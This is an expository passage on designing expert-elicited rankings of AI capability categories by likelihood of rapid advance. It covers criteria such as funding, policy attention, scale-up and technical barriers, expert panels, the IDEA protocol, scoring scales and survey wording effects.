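Even when everyone uses the same measure, a category can stand out because it is improving fast, because it is near a threshold that matters, or because it has beaten expectations. Here are invented task lengths for three categories over one year:

| Category | Start of year | Experts' forecast for end of year | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 minutes | 64 minutes | 32 minutes |
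| B | 3 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| C | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

Each category ranks first under one of three definitions of rapid advance. A advanced fastest, with four doublings, against two for C and one for B. If the threshold that matters is an eight-hour working day, B is closest, since it needs less than half of another doubling while the other two need more than three. C exceeded its forecast the most, reaching four times the length the experts had predicted, while B only matched its forecast and A fell short.

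Hobbs and colleagues' projections also show that the category that improves fastest may not be the one that handles the longest tasks. Their figures imply that in 2025 AI could handle computer-use tasks of about a minute and a half and could drive for about an hour and a half without human help. If progress slows, they project three hours for computer use and ten hours for driving by mid-2030. Computer use doubles almost seven times and driving fewer than three, but only driving passes eight hours. If progress continues at its current rate, computer use overtakes driving, reaching tasks of more than a month while driving reaches a day.

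*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) is an example of ranking by distance. It compares AI's current levels on the nine scales with the levels each occupation requires. AI came closest to the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and was furthest from those of jobs that depend on judgement in context, understanding other people and taking responsibility. A small gap doesn't show that AI is closing it quickly.

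Surprise is harder to forecast, because experts who expected a category to beat their prediction would raise the prediction. A ranking by likely surprise therefore needs a baseline other than the experts' own current predictions, such as last year's survey or a continuation of the past trend. Such a ranking could be useful to a government that has already planned around that baseline.

Organisers who rank categories by rapid advance should ask about speed and report distance separately. They could define a rapid advance as two doublings of task length within two years, on tasks they select before the scoring and withhold from developers. For creativity or social interaction, judges could compare the best old and new systems on the same assignments without knowing which is which, and the organisers would decide beforehand how often the new system has to win. It's hard to make that test exactly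 as demanding as two doublings of task length, so ranking creativity just above software engineering would deserve less trust than ranking web navigation just above it.

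## The four criteria: funding, policy attention, scale-up and technical barriers

Once organisers have decided what counts as a rapid advance, they need experts to score the factors that might cause or prevent one. Zakaria's presentation of the biological index has no questions they could copy, so they have to write their own for funding, policy attention, scale-up interventions and technical barriers. This is harder than it looks, because two well-informed experts could give opposite scores to a seemingly clear question, such as "How well funded is protein engineering?", and both be right.

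### Funding

A better question would be "How much will funders spend on protein engineering over the next two years, compared with the last two?", because it is specific about the money and the period. Funding pays for the researchers, computers and experiments that produce advances, but the advances come later. A grant that starts this year may pay for a student who begins next year and publishes two years after that. Funders have therefore probably already spent much of the money that will produce advances within a two-year forecast.

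A field's level of funding and the recent change in that funding can lead to different scores. Suppose one field gets $1 billion every year, while another goes from $10 million to $50 million. The first can afford far more work. But if progress in both fields has been slow, only the second field's increase gives experts a new reason to expect faster progress. Experts who give a single funding score have to choose between level and change, and they won't all choose the same one.

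According to ITIF (2021), an American technology policy think tank, OECD economists found that 13 public agencies in eight countries raised their spending on AI-related research from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019, an increase of about 17% a year. The study shows that researchers can measure public funding for AI, but organisers would need the same figures for each category to rank them, because a rise that every category shares leaves the order unchanged.

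Public and private money can also move in opposite directions. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026) describes cuts to American government funding for the life sciences alongside large private investments in AI and biology. By the spring edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), some academic laboratories could continue existing work but not start new projects. Meanwhile, Anthropic had bought Coefficient Bio, a drug-discovery start-up, and OpenAI had formed partnerships with two biotechnology companies. A university expert might therefore score funding as falling while a company expert scores it as rising. Private funders also tend to back work they expect to lead to a product, and companies often keep the results to themselves, so a category could advance quickly without outsiders noticing.

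Funding for general-purpose models is the hardest to assign to a category. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes AI agents as systems that combine a general model's reasoning with planning, memory and the use of outside tools. An agent that can run protein-design software may help biologists even if spending on protein engineering has not risen. It may also only make the existing software easier to use, without improving its designs. Whether that counts as an advance depends on the organisers' definition.

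Spending on general-purpose models affects the ranking when it benefits some categories more than others. Categories whose work happens mostly on computers will probably gain more than those that depend on slow experiments. Organisers can ask about this separately: "If nobody increased spending on this category, how much would better general-purpose models improve it?"

### Does funding predict growth?

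Organisers could measure funding using grant databases, company announcements or the acknowledgements in research papers. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney et al., 2021) used acknowledgements. Several of the researchers worked at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. CSET uses the same type of growth forecast as the paper to find the research areas likely to be most active.

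They sorted 104.9 million papers into 126,915 clusters, each a group of papers linked by citations. In 600 of these clusters, most of the papers were about AI and there had been at least 20 publications in the past year. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict which clusters would have "extreme growth", meaning that a cluster's share of the world's scientific output would rise by at least 8% a year from May 2020 to May 2023. The model used how new the papers were, how recently other papers had cited them, how many had appeared in leading journals and conferences, and how long ago the cluster's share had peaked. It didn't use funding. It predicted extreme growth for 161 of the 600 AI clusters, or 26.8%.

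For each of six public funders, Rahkovsky and colleagues then looked at the clusters in which the funder had supported more than its median share of papers. Because the cutoff is the median, these are about half the clusters, so it's possible to estimate what share of the other half the model also picked.

| Funder | Picked for extreme growth, among clusters the funder favoured | Picked, among the other clusters (calculated) |
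|---|---|---|
| European Research Council | 36% | 17% |
| US National Science Foundation | 35% | 19% |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | 31% | 23% |
| US National Institutes of Health | 30% | 24% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 27% | 27% |
| European Commission | 22% | 32% |

Rahkovsky and colleagues describe the funders' record as only slightly better than chance, which seems too modest for the top two funders. The model picked clusters favoured by the European Research Council about twice as often as it picked other clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues compared each funder with the average for all 600 clusters, which makes the difference look smaller because that average includes the clusters the funder favoured.

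But the table doesn't show that funding causes growth. Funders may have chosen clusters because they were already growing, which the researchers list as an open question. The European Commission favoured clusters that the model picked less often than the rest, but that isn't a good reason to think its money slowed their growth.

The growth was also forecast rather than measured. When the researchers tested the model on earlier years, they scored it by dividing its correct picks by the sum of its correct picks, false alarms and misses. The score averaged 0.19 for AI clusters and ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. If the model picked about as many clusters as actually had extreme growth, a score of 0.19 means that about one in three picks was right. The forecast period ended in May 2023, so anyone with the same data could now use the actual growth.

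Growth in papers isn't the same as growth in capability, either. Computer vision accounted for 49.3% of the 161 clusters, and language processing for about 12%. Ranking the fields by these numbers would have put vision far ahead of language for the three-year period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, though vision may have had more clusters to begin with.

Acknowledgements also miss most private money, because companies have little reason to acknowledge funding their own research. About 83% of the papers acknowledged no funder.

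More recent evidence gives another reason to doubt that more money always means more capability. The open-source program Boltz-1 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules about as well as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. According to Teran, Boltz-1's developers released it six months after AlphaFold 3 and trained it with a quarter of the computing power. This shows that a category's total funding is a poor guide to what its next advance will cost. It doesn't show that AlphaFold 3 was a waste of money, because copying an advance is usually cheaper than making it first. Our World in Data also points out that earlier advances in AI came when the field had less money and fewer people.

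Funding partly follows progress, and treating it only as a cause is probably the most common mistake with this criterion. Investors rush into a field after a breakthrough, so funding can peak just as the easy gains run out. A published ranking may also attract money to the categories at the top.

### Policy attention

Governments can speed up a category by funding research programmes or promising to buy the products, and they can slow it down by requiring licences or limiting who may use a system. Both count as attention, so "How much attention do governments give this category?" is a bad question because the answer doesn't show whether that attention will help or hinder progress.

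Current examples of government support include Britain's AI for Science Strategy, published in November 2025, and the American government's Genesis Mission. *AI for Engineering Biology* (Boucsein, 2026), a report on a British government symposium with the University of Edinburgh, says that the British strategy made engineering biology a priority, while the Genesis Mission emphasises scaling up biotechnology. Engineering biology is the British term for designing and producing useful things with living systems.

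One example of a restrictive bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026. It would require companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen orders and verify customers' identities, which they now do voluntarily. Researchers who design a new protein usually need DNA that encodes it, so slow or expensive screening could delay their experiments, though fast screening would hardly affect them. The bill's prospects in Congress were unclear when Teran finished the spring scan, so an expert would have to estimate both its chance of passing and its effect.

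A single policy can also both speed up and slow down progress. Teran describes a November 2025 executive order that aims to advance American work on AI and biology but requires "uniform and stringent data access and management processes" for collaborators outside the federal government. The money and data could speed up some projects, while the access rules could delay others.

Organisers should therefore ask for two scores, one for support and one for restriction. A single scale from "strongly slows" to "strongly speeds up" would be better than asking about attention. But on that scale, a category with a big government programme and a strict licensing law could end up in the middle, next to one that no government has noticed, even though the first has a much less certain future.

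In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to approved cybersecurity partners, and the White House asked it not to release the model more widely. Limiting access reduced the number of people who could use the model, but not its capabilities. If a ranking defines rapid advance as improvement in the best system in each category, experts should give an access limit little weight unless it also slows further development.

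Organisers could count budgets, government contracts and laws in force instead of asking for an overall impression. They would need to separate speeches and proposals from money spent and rules that apply, because a minister can announce the same programme repeatedly before any money is spent on it.

There is little evidence that policy attention predicts progress. The British and American programmes are too new to judge. Teran reports that American export controls on advanced hardware have had limited effect on the pace of AI development abroad. During the period covered by the spring scan, experts saw only steady refinement in biological tools, while policy changed more. If policy attention quickly produced capability, the tools might have improved more, although a few months is a short test.

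Policy attention often follows progress. In *AI adoption by the Engineering Biology community* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) cites AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures as one reason for its interest in the field. Anyone who later finds that fields with a lot of attention advanced quickly will need to check which came first.

Governments also pay attention to a category when they fear misuse, so a high score on this criterion may mean only that the category's tools are dangerous, not that they are about to improve.

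### Scale-up interventions

To score scale-up interventions, an expert might ask which planned efforts will give the category more data, computing power or laboratory capacity, how much they will add, and when researchers will be able to use it. Timing matters because an automated laboratory that opens in 2029 can't contribute to advances forecast for 2028.

AI models learn patterns from examples, so more data usually makes them more accurate, but the returns tend to fall. For many models, error declines roughly as a power of the amount of data. If the error is proportional to N^-0.1, for example, where N is the number of examples, every doubling of the data cuts the error by about 7%, because 2^-0.1 is about 0.93. If each example takes one experiment, going from 1,000 examples to 2,000 takes 1,000 new experiments, while going from 1 million to 2 million takes a million for the same 7%. Halving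 the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

The exponent of 0.1 is invented, and the real one differs between problems. Researchers can estimate it by training the same model on a quarter, half and then all of their existing data. If the error is still falling steeply when they use everything, more data of the same kind will probably help. If the curve has flattened, they need a different kind of data or a better model. Organisers could measure these curves instead of relying on an expert's feeling that a category "needs more data".

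Computing power has a similar limit. A larger model can learn more from a large dataset, but extra computing power won't reveal facts that aren't in the data. Boltz-1 also shows that the computing power a task needs can drop quickly, so a big new allocation may matter less than it seems.

Laboratory automation helps most when it speeds up the slowest step. Suppose a team takes one day to design a protein, three days to make it and six days to test it. Software that designs proteins instantly shortens the cycle from ten days to nine. Robots that halve the time for making and testing shorten it to five and a half. If design then becomes the step that delays the work, faster software becomes useful again.

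Better models can also substitute for laboratory capacity. Teran describes how researchers used Evo, a model trained on DNA, to design 302 versions of a virus that infects bacteria, of which 16, or about one in 19, were viable. A model that succeeded half the time would give the same laboratory more than nine times as many working designs without adding robots.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have run one of the clearest programmes for generating biological data automatically. According to Teran, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and carried out 36,000 experiments in a closed loop, where the results of each round guide the next without a person having to choose what to do.

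It's hard to know how much 36,000 experiments should raise a category's score. If they vary the conditions of one process, they may improve that process a lot and teach the model little about anything else. The experts in the spring scan said that automated laboratories for hire could run particular workflows but couldn't switch between tasks as a human researcher can. Teran also notes that some facilities can make and test hundreds of thousands of AI-generated molecules a week, which makes 36,000 sound small. But a quick test of whether a molecule sticks to its target is worth less than a slow test of what it does in a living cell, so a count of experiments has the same weakness as a count of tools.

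### Data or algorithms?

The expected value of a data programme depends on whether data limits progress in the category. Some of the experts Teran interviewed thought biologists already had enough data and only needed "something smart enough to connect the dots". Others thought the existing data was too messy and incomplete for AI to make big leaps.

Data is probably the limit on progress. Biologists have mostly studied a few organisms and common proteins, so models have little data to learn from about the rest. Laboratories measure things differently and often don't record their methods. Data from failed experiments would help models predict what doesn't work, but participants at Boucsein's symposium pointed out that journals are rarely willing to publish them and companies keep theirs secret. The participants agreed that progress would require generating data systematically on a scale nobody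 has tried.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the symposium's topic probably led participants to talk about data. The British government organised it to test the claim that data generation and use had to change, and invited more than 80 people who could speak about AI or engineering biology. Participants also disagreed about which data to collect. Some wanted to understand basic biology first, while others wanted data from engineered cells because engineers can often make something work without fully understanding it.

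The case for algorithms starts with the gains researchers have made without a large new dataset. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and earlier programs had access to many of the same structures. RFdiffusion3, a protein-design program from the University of Washington, runs about ten times as fast as the previous version. The added speed lets researchers try more designs, though it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Teran also suggests that models built on physics may be able to design enzymes unlike any in the training data.

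AlphaFold supports both sides to some extent, because its developers needed both the old data and a new method to get so much out of it. This makes it difficult to settle the dispute by looking at successful systems. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, has reported large improvements in its drug-design system and credits both private data and private methods, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

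A fair test would change one thing at a time. Here are invented success rates for a protein-design system:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 20% | 35% |
| New algorithm | 25% | 50% |

New data alone adds 15 percentage points, and the new algorithm alone adds 5. Together they add 30, which is 10 more than the sum of their separate gains. An expert who only compared data with algorithms would choose data and miss the extra gain from improving both.

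An expert's opinion on this one dispute could decide all their scale-up scores. Someone who thinks data is the limit will give high scores to every category with a new data programme. If that belief is wrong, the errors won't cancel out, because they all favour the categories with programmes. Organisers can ask experts about the dispute separately for each category, since data might well be the limit in vaccine design and algorithms the limit in protein engineering.

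### Technical barriers

Experts often cite shortages in a category, some of which money can fix. If a laboratory has too few robots but can buy more within six months, a two-year forecast should count the shortage under funding or scale-up rather than technical barriers. To identify technical barriers, it can help to ask what would still prevent a rapid advance by the end of the forecast period if funders doubled their spending tomorrow.

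Some barriers remain because nobody knows how to solve a problem, some because a process takes time, such as growing cells or following patients in a clinical trial, and some because people need to agree. Boucsein reports that it often isn't clear what data for training AI in engineering biology should look like, even though laboratories keep producing it. One panellist worried that researchers would have to go back and fix five years of data. More money could make this worse by helping laboratories produce data in the wrong format sooner.

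Survey questions about barriers can easily draw answers about barriers to using AI rather than to advancing it. In the DSIT survey, 52% of respondents said a lack of trust in AI's outputs was a barrier in their own organisation, and 46% named skills gaps. A laboratory can refuse to use a very good protein-design program, for example, because nobody there knows how it works. When the survey asked how the department could help, the most common answer was funding and investment, at 25%, but respondents who might receive the money have an interest in giving that answer. The organisers contacted about 26,000 people and also shared an open link, but received only 368 responses, a tiny fraction of the field.

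Organisers could measure some barriers by testing systems on cases unlike those they learned from, or by tracking the share of designs that work in the laboratory. A share that has not risen for three years despite more money and data is better evidence of a barrier than an expert's impression.

A barrier can cap progress instead of subtracting from it as a budget cut does. If a team's models design 1,000 proteins a day but its laboratory can test only 50, testing capacity limits what the team can learn. Doubling the number of designs, or the money for design, won't help unless the team also gets better at choosing which designs to test.

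Simply adding up the scores can hide a barrier that blocks progress. Suppose category A scores 5 out of 5 for each of funding, helpful policy and scale-up, but has a barrier with a severity of 5. Category B scores 3 on each of the helpful criteria and has a barrier with a severity of 1. If the organisers add the helpful scores and subtract the barrier, A gets 10 and B gets 8, so A ranks first even if its barrier makes a rapid advance impossible. To avoid this, organisers need to ask experts how far each category could advance with its barrier still in place.

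Experts can struggle to identify which barriers will last, as happened in mathematics. When Epoch AI introduced its FrontierMath questions in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to resist AI for at least several years. Epoch AI later added a harder tier, which AI had saturated by September 2026, less than two years after Tao's remark. It isn't clear how much of this progress came from spending and how much from new ideas. But an expert who capped the score for mathematics in 2024 because of these problems would have set it much too low.

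Biological models have had more trouble with cases that differ from their training data. The experts in Teran's winter scan saw this as a fundamental limit and expected it to constrain progress over the next two to five years. In the spring, Teran reported that the weakness persisted in new tests. A November 2025 study in *Nature Communications* found that general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised models at predicting gene activity.

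This barrier has held so far, but the two scans are only months apart. It may also be partly due to how the models were tested. In a separate comparison on viral mutations, narrow tools mostly beat large general models, but the general models had no extra training on viral sequences. With that training, the gap might shrink or disappear.

Two cases can't show how often experts get this right. Organisers could gather better evidence by asking experts for the probability that each barrier will fall before the forecast ends, then recording their answers and the outcomes. They should also ask whether researchers could go around the barrier. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating each step of the folding, so its developers didn't have to solve the whole physics of folding. Someone could have correctly judged that physics to be hard and still been wrong to treat it as a limit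 on structure prediction.

### Counting the same thing three times

Funding, policy attention and scale-up often rise together because one decision causes all three. For example, Britain's AI for Science Strategy covers data, computing power, research teams and automated laboratories, according to DSIT. An expert could raise a category's score for policy attention because the strategy exists, for funding because it brings money, and for scale-up because the money will pay for laboratories.

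If the four criteria have equal weight, a strategy that raises three of the scores by one point each raises the average by 0.75. A discovery that removes a technical barrier might raise only one score by a point, which raises the average by 0.25. The strategy would then count three times as much as the discovery, even if both had the same effect on progress.

A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated across categories, and 1 means they move together perfectly. If k criteria have an average correlation of r, the average of their scores carries about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) unrelated criteria. Three criteria are therefore equivalent to 1.5 unrelated ones at a correlation of 0.5 and about 1.2 at 0.8, so organisers who think they have three separate reasons to expect progress may have little more than one.

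Checking the correlation between the scores would help, but a ranking has too few categories to measure it well. With eight categories, as in the biological index, an observed correlation of 0.5 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. A strong correlation can also arise because experts who like a category give it high scores on everything, as with the remedies for unemployment in Gordon and Helmer's study.

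Double counting happens when an expert gives credit for two criteria but one matters only because of its effect on the other. If a government grant does nothing except pay for a laboratory, an expert who has already counted the laboratory should give the grant no extra credit. Correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. A charity might fund a new laboratory for a category in the same year that a government cuts the cost of experiments in that category. Both would contribute to progress, so the expert should count both.

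Organisers can find most of these cases by asking experts to write down the event behind each score. If the same strategy appears under policy attention, funding and scale-up, organisers can count it once, under scale-up, because new laboratories and data affect the capability most directly. Money the government has promised but not yet assigned can stay under funding.

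## Choosing experts and asking for their scores

After writing their questions, organisers have to find people to answer them. For a category such as protein engineering, they could ask protein engineers, AI researchers who build the underlying models, or superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

A protein engineer knows which laboratory results are solid and which problems have stopped people for years. An AI researcher may know that a new training method is about to reach biology. A superforecaster may know neither, but has practice checking how often changes of this size have happened before and making a numerical forecast from that. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, use "superforecaster" mainly for people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.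 That tournament was about geopolitics, so it's an assumption that the skill carries over to laboratory automation.

### Specialists and outsiders

Specialists can be too pessimistic or too optimistic about their own field. Someone who has watched ten years of announced breakthroughs come to nothing may score the field as harder than it is, while someone raising money for a start-up in it has an incentive to believe that a breakthrough is close. If only protein engineers score protein engineering and only automation specialists score automation, the ranking will partly reflect how optimistic each profession is.

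Organisers can look for this by having everyone score every category and recording each person's field. Here are some invented averages:

| Category | Specialists in the category | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Protein engineering | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Laboratory automation | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The specialists ranked protein engineering first, while everyone else ranked automation first. The gap of 1.5 points doesn't show who is right, because the protein engineers may have seen unpublished results or may be talking up their own work. But it does give the organisers a reason to ask the protein engineers to explain their scores before anyone scores again. Access to unpublished knowledge is also a reason to consult experts in the first place. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* makes this point in comparing expert panels with automated web searches, which cover more material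 but can't find what nobody has put online.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, report that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor predictors of who will give good judgements. The best predictor is past performance on similar questions, but organisers rarely know this. Their main criterion is therefore whether a person can understand the questions. They recommend 10 to 20 people who differ in age, background and specialism, since groups gain little accuracy beyond about 6 to 12 members.

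That advice is hard to follow for a ranking. Two specialists for each of eight categories would take up 16 places before the organisers invited any superforecasters. With only one specialist per category, nobody could distinguish that person's quirks from the field's opinion.

The people who accept an invitation may also differ from those who ignore it. Murphy and colleagues listed 1,640 people in the AI industry, and 57 of them (about 3.5%) took part. Among policy specialists, 96 of 881 (about 11%) did. The industry group probably includes many of the people who know most about next year's systems and many who gain from optimism about them. Murphy and colleagues give more weight to answers from underrepresented kinds of people, which helps only if those who answered think like similar people who didn't.

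For questions about AI in general, the choice of experts doesn't seem to matter much. Murphy and colleagues found small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall, but not on every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037.

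None of these comparisons tests whether specialists overrate or underrate their own category. Using more specialists would not necessarily produce agreement either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a version of Delphi with a proper discussion between two rounds of private answers. Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions, and tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011.

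Preparation takes two weeks to four months. Hemming and colleagues suggest that at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the draft questions for ambiguity. They also advise asking at most 15 to 20 questions per day of face-to-face work, because experts get tired. Scoring eight categories on four criteria takes 32 answers, so it would need two days or a second panel.

In the first round, the experts investigate the questions and answer alone. They can use any source and talk to anyone except the other panellists. For the probability of an event, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess. This order makes them think about extreme cases before they settle on a number. For a quantity, they also give their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within their bounds.

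The analyst then puts everyone's ranges on the same footing. Suppose an expert's best guess is that 30% of a system's protein designs will work in 2028, with bounds of 20% and 50%, and the expert is 60% confident in those bounds. To estimate the range that would make the expert 80% confident, the analyst multiplies each bound's distance from the best guess by 80/60:

- lower bound: 30 − (30 − 20) × 80/60 ≈ 17%
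- upper bound: 30 + (50 − 30) × 80/60 ≈ 57%

Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that experts are less overconfident when they have to choose the confidence level themselves, which is a reason to ask for it even though it is later adjusted away. The stretching is crude, but an expert who thinks the new range is wrong can change it in the second round.

During the discussion, the experts see a graph of everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator picks answers that differ and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is for checking whether people understood the question in the same way and for sharing evidence, not for reaching a consensus. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these, usually with a simple average.

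In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at Rib Reef, part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one expert answered 0.5 or less, but the other answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion removed a large error, but this is a single case that the protocol's developers chose, and an average less sensitive to extreme answers would have removed most of the error without any discussion.

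Organisers also have to decide when to show experts background data. Hemming and colleagues would wait until after the first round, because people's answers drift towards any number they see, even an irrelevant one. Murphy and colleagues include past figures with their questions to save experts time. In one question, they told the panel that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, and the median forecast for 2030 was 18%. A later version of the source implied about 4.1%. The 18% forecast is nine times the first figure but about four times the second, and nobody knows what the experts would have answered if they had seen the newer figure. For a ranking, it seems safest to hold the data back at first, then provide it for every category or for none.

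### Scoring a horizon scan twice

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) used the IDEA protocol to choose 20 issues that could soon matter in bioengineering. Thirty-eight participants submitted two to five issues each, which came to 83 after the organisers merged duplicates. Each participant then scored every issue from 0 to 1,000 on a combination of plausibility, novelty and impact, with no ties allowed, and said whether they had heard of it before.

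The 41 issues with the highest average scores went to a workshop in Cambridge in October 2019. At least two participants had studied each issue as "cynics". The group discussed each one for about ten minutes, and whoever had proposed it had to stay silent until three others had spoken. Everyone then scored it again in private.

Of the final 20 issues, 11 had been outside the top 20 after the first round, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that the discussion changed people's minds. But 21 of the 41 shortlisted issues had started outside the top 20, so a random draw of 20 from the shortlist would have included about ten of those 21. The first scores therefore barely predicted which shortlisted issues would reach the final 20.

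Perhaps the discussion was that persuasive, or perhaps the first scores were mostly noise, since the participants had to judge so many issues from short descriptions. Thirteen of the 38 also missed the workshop, so some of the change may have come from losing their scores. Organisers could separate these explanations by asking a few experts to score everything twice without joining the discussion. If those experts' rankings also changed completely, the discussion would explain less of the change.

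Kemp and colleagues grouped the final 20 issues by when they would matter most, and put function-based protein design in the group for the next five years. They didn't publish the issues in ranked order, because that would have exaggerated small differences in scores.

They also decided against scoring plausibility, novelty and impact separately, which they thought would burden participants for little benefit. That makes sense for a scan that only has to produce a list, but it would be a mistake for a ranking by likelihood of rapid advance, because a category could score high just for being new or important. They rejected uncertainty ranges too, because they thought experts are bad at judging their own uncertainty. Hemming and colleagues accept that experts are overconfident but think better questions can reduce the problem. Their approach seems better for rankings, since without ranges readers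 can't see whether first and second place overlap.

One of the scan's additions was that the organisers secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues. Six of their nine proposals reached the shortlist and four (44%) reached the final list, compared with 24% of all 83 issues. With only nine proposals this could be luck, but the addition is well worth copying because it's an easy way to get unusual categories considered.

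### What does "4 out of 5" mean?

One expert may give a 4 to any category that is doing well, while another gives it only to the best they have ever seen. Kemp and colleagues therefore converted each participant's scores to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a score is from that person's own average. If one expert scores three categories 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their z-scores are identical.

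This works for ordering categories, but it discards the fact that the first expert expects little progress anywhere and the second expects a lot. Readers would want to know that when judging how likely a rapid advance is.

Written anchors deal with the problem earlier by describing what particular scores mean. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* used a scale from 1 to 1,000 with a description at each end. A score of 1,000 meant that an issue was poorly known and likely to have substantial environmental effects. A score of 1 meant that it was either already well known or unlikely to matter. Those are very different reasons for a low score, and the scale had no description for 500.

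A better scale would measure one thing and define what several of the scores mean. For funding, a 1 could mean that spending on the category will fall by at least a quarter over the next two years, a 3 that it will stay within 10% of its current level, and a 5 that it will at least double. If two experts then answer 2 and 4, they disagree about future spending and can compare their evidence.

Even with anchors, readers can't check a score for "likelihood of rapid advance" unless it comes with a prediction. They can't prove a single probability wrong from one event, but they can check many probabilities together. If someone gives 70% to each of 100 separate events and 30 happen, they were badly overconfident.

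Organisers can also reward honest probabilities. One method is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Experts minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For example, if an expert believes there is a 70% chance, answering 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

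### Rewriting a vague question

Here is a typical vague question:

> How likely is protein engineering to advance rapidly in the next two years? (1 = very unlikely, 5 = very likely)

And here is a version that readers could check:

> In January 2027, a named laboratory will test the best available AI system on 50 protein-design tasks that it has kept secret. In January 2029, it will give the same tasks to the best system then available. What is the probability that the share of designs that work will at least double? Give your lowest plausible value, your highest plausible value and your best guess.

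The second version is longer but still leaves gaps. If the first system succeeds on 60% of the tasks, the share can't double, so the organisers need a different threshold for that case. They also have to decide what happens if the laboratory closes or a developer refuses to let it test a system.

Even experienced question writers miss such problems. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about the use of AI in school lessons because so many people misunderstood it. In the 2026 survey that asked about eight-hour software tasks, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long the longest tasks would be on which AI would succeed 80% of the time by the end of the year. It gave a starting figure of 1.5 hours, but METR added a new model's result before the survey closed, so late respondents could have known more than early ones. Organisers can fix a date after which new evidence doesn't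 count, or at least record when each person answered.

### Tasks or occupations?

Changing a question's wording can move the answers by decades. The best-known example comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation will be fully automatable. The two questions sound almost the same, since an occupation consists of tasks.

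The researchers gave very different answers for tasks and occupations. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the main results of the latest edition, which appeared in September 2026. The median year for a 50% chance was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years. The gap was even larger in the previous edition, at 69 years, with medians of 2047 and 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes that edition, which drew 2,778 researchers.

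The wording also affects how quickly opinion seems to be changing. Between the two editions, the date moved 5 years closer for tasks and 18 years closer for occupations.

According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions probably explain part of it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that automating all labour requires companies to adopt the technology, while doing every task requires only the capability. But if the question is about when occupations could be automated, adoption shouldn't matter much. Alternatively, "every occupation" may make people think of the job they find hardest to imagine a machine doing, such as priest or nursery teacher, while "every task" doesn't.

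AI Impacts also collected these answers in December 2024, more than 18 months before publication. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at these venues.

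Wording some categories as tasks and others as occupations can distort a ranking. If organisers ask when AI will be able to "write and test software" and when it will be able to "replace a radiologist", the second category may rank lower only because it names an occupation. Using the same kind of wording for every category should remove most of this effect, though not necessarily all, since some occupations are easier than others to think of as a list of tasks.

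Smaller changes matter too. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition can move dates by 10 to 15 years. The form of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X".

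AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends, with moderate confidence, combining the answers to both wordings for tasks and occupations. But for a ranking, it's more useful to keep them separate at first. Organisers could give each wording to a random half of the panel and check whether the categories come out in the same order. If they don't, the difference between the two lists roughly measures how much the ranking depends on the wording.

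### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

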